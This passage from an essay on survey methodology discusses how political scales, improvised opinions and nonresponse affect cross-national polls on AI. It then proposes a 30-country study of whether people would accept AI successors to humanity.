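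A scale from left to right and a scale from liberal to conservative can give different results, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Cologna and colleagues used both and found that, across all 68 countries, conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did, but people on the right trusted them very slightly more than people on the left did. In the United States, trust was related to being liberal but not to being on the left.

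"Liberal" means different things in different countries. In Australia the Liberal Party is the main party of the right, and in much of Europe "liberal" suggests support for free markets. Some people are also conservative about family life but left-wing about taxes, so a liberal-conservative scale and a left-right scale may measure different parts of their politics.

Most countries showed no credible link between political orientation and trust in scientists on either scale. Cologna and colleagues suggest that the attitudes of political leaders may matter more than ideology. Researchers who study attitudes to AI outside the United States should use both scales and ask separately about social and economic issues.

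### Opinions formed on the spot

People will give opinions on things they have never considered. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. When Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans about AI risk in 2023, it warned that researchers need to make sure they are measuring meaningful attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions".

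It also pointed out that someone who says they are "concerned" that AI might end the human race could mean that this is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Liberals and conservatives, or young and old people, could differ in which of these they mean.

Probably few people have a settled view on whether a machine civilisation would be a worthy successor to humanity. Those who form an answer during the interview will probably draw on whatever comes to mind, such as a film or the previous question. Such answers still have some value, since people's first reactions may shape their later views, but the answers could easily change after five minutes of discussion.

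Letting people decline to answer helps, but people in some countries decline more often than in others. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, the share who said they could not assess the military uses of AI ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Women, older people and people with less education were more likely to give no answer to any of the questions. If a survey pushes people who would otherwise decline to answer, and many choose the midpoint, groups that differ only in how many people have an opinion will appear to hold different opinions.

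Results also depend on how researchers count people who give no opinion. In Flanders and Nungsari's data, 57% of those who called AI either good or bad for humanity called it good. That group makes up 47% of all 40,960 respondents, who include people who had not heard of AI or did not know. The data show no respondents in Morocco or Singapore as unaware of AI, which may reflect how interviewers asked the question there.

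### A study that could settle the question

To find out how acceptance of machine successors varies with culture, researchers would need random samples from about 30 countries. To separate the effects of religion from those of wealth and region, the sample would need to include poor and rich Christian countries, Muslim countries in Africa and Asia, and Buddhist countries outside East Asia, such as Sri Lanka. With 1,500 people in each country, the study would need about 45,000 interviews, not many more than Flanders and Nungsari analysed. Adding a few questions to an existing international survey would be the cheapest way to collect this data.

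Each participant would read short descriptions of three futures: human extinction with no successor, human extinction with an AI successor, and AI rule over living people. They would say how likely each future is and, separately, how good or bad it would be. The descriptions should state whether the AIs are conscious and, in the extinction cases, how humans died out, because participants would otherwise make different assumptions. Half the participants, chosen at random, could read that the AIs preserve human culture, and the other half that the AIs know nothing about it.

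Participants would then see two futures at a time and choose the worse one. Someone who adds half a point to every rating, or avoids the ends of a scale, can still say whether an empty planet is worse than one inhabited by machines. The order of the options should be random, because careless respondents may always pick the first. Participants should also be able to answer "I have no view".

Before the main survey, interviewers in each country should ask a few dozen people to explain in their own words what they take "AI", "extinction" and "successor" to mean. In countries with several languages, researchers could randomly assign bilingual people a language to answer in. Any difference between the language groups would then come from the wording or the language itself. A month later, researchers should ask some participants the same questions again. If many people change their answers without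 having learned anything new, their first answers were probably improvised.

Religion needs several measures, including affiliation, attendance, private practice, and beliefs about God, souls and human uniqueness. The analysis should then separate individuals from countries:

acceptance = a + b × (own religiosity − country average) + c × country average + other factors

Here *a* is a constant, *b* compares people within the same country and can vary by country, and *c* compares more religious countries with less religious ones. The same model would work for comfort with robots, political ideology or age.

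If Japanese participants preferred an AI heir to an empty planet more often than Americans did, both in the paired choices and when asked again a month later, response style or improvised answers would be unlikely to explain the gap. With 1,500 people in each country, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the two countries differed only in their ratings, the more likely explanation would be that people in each country use the scale differently. To attribute a real gap to East Asian culture, researchers would also need to find it in South Korea, China and Taiwan, and not in Western countries with similar incomes and experience of AI.
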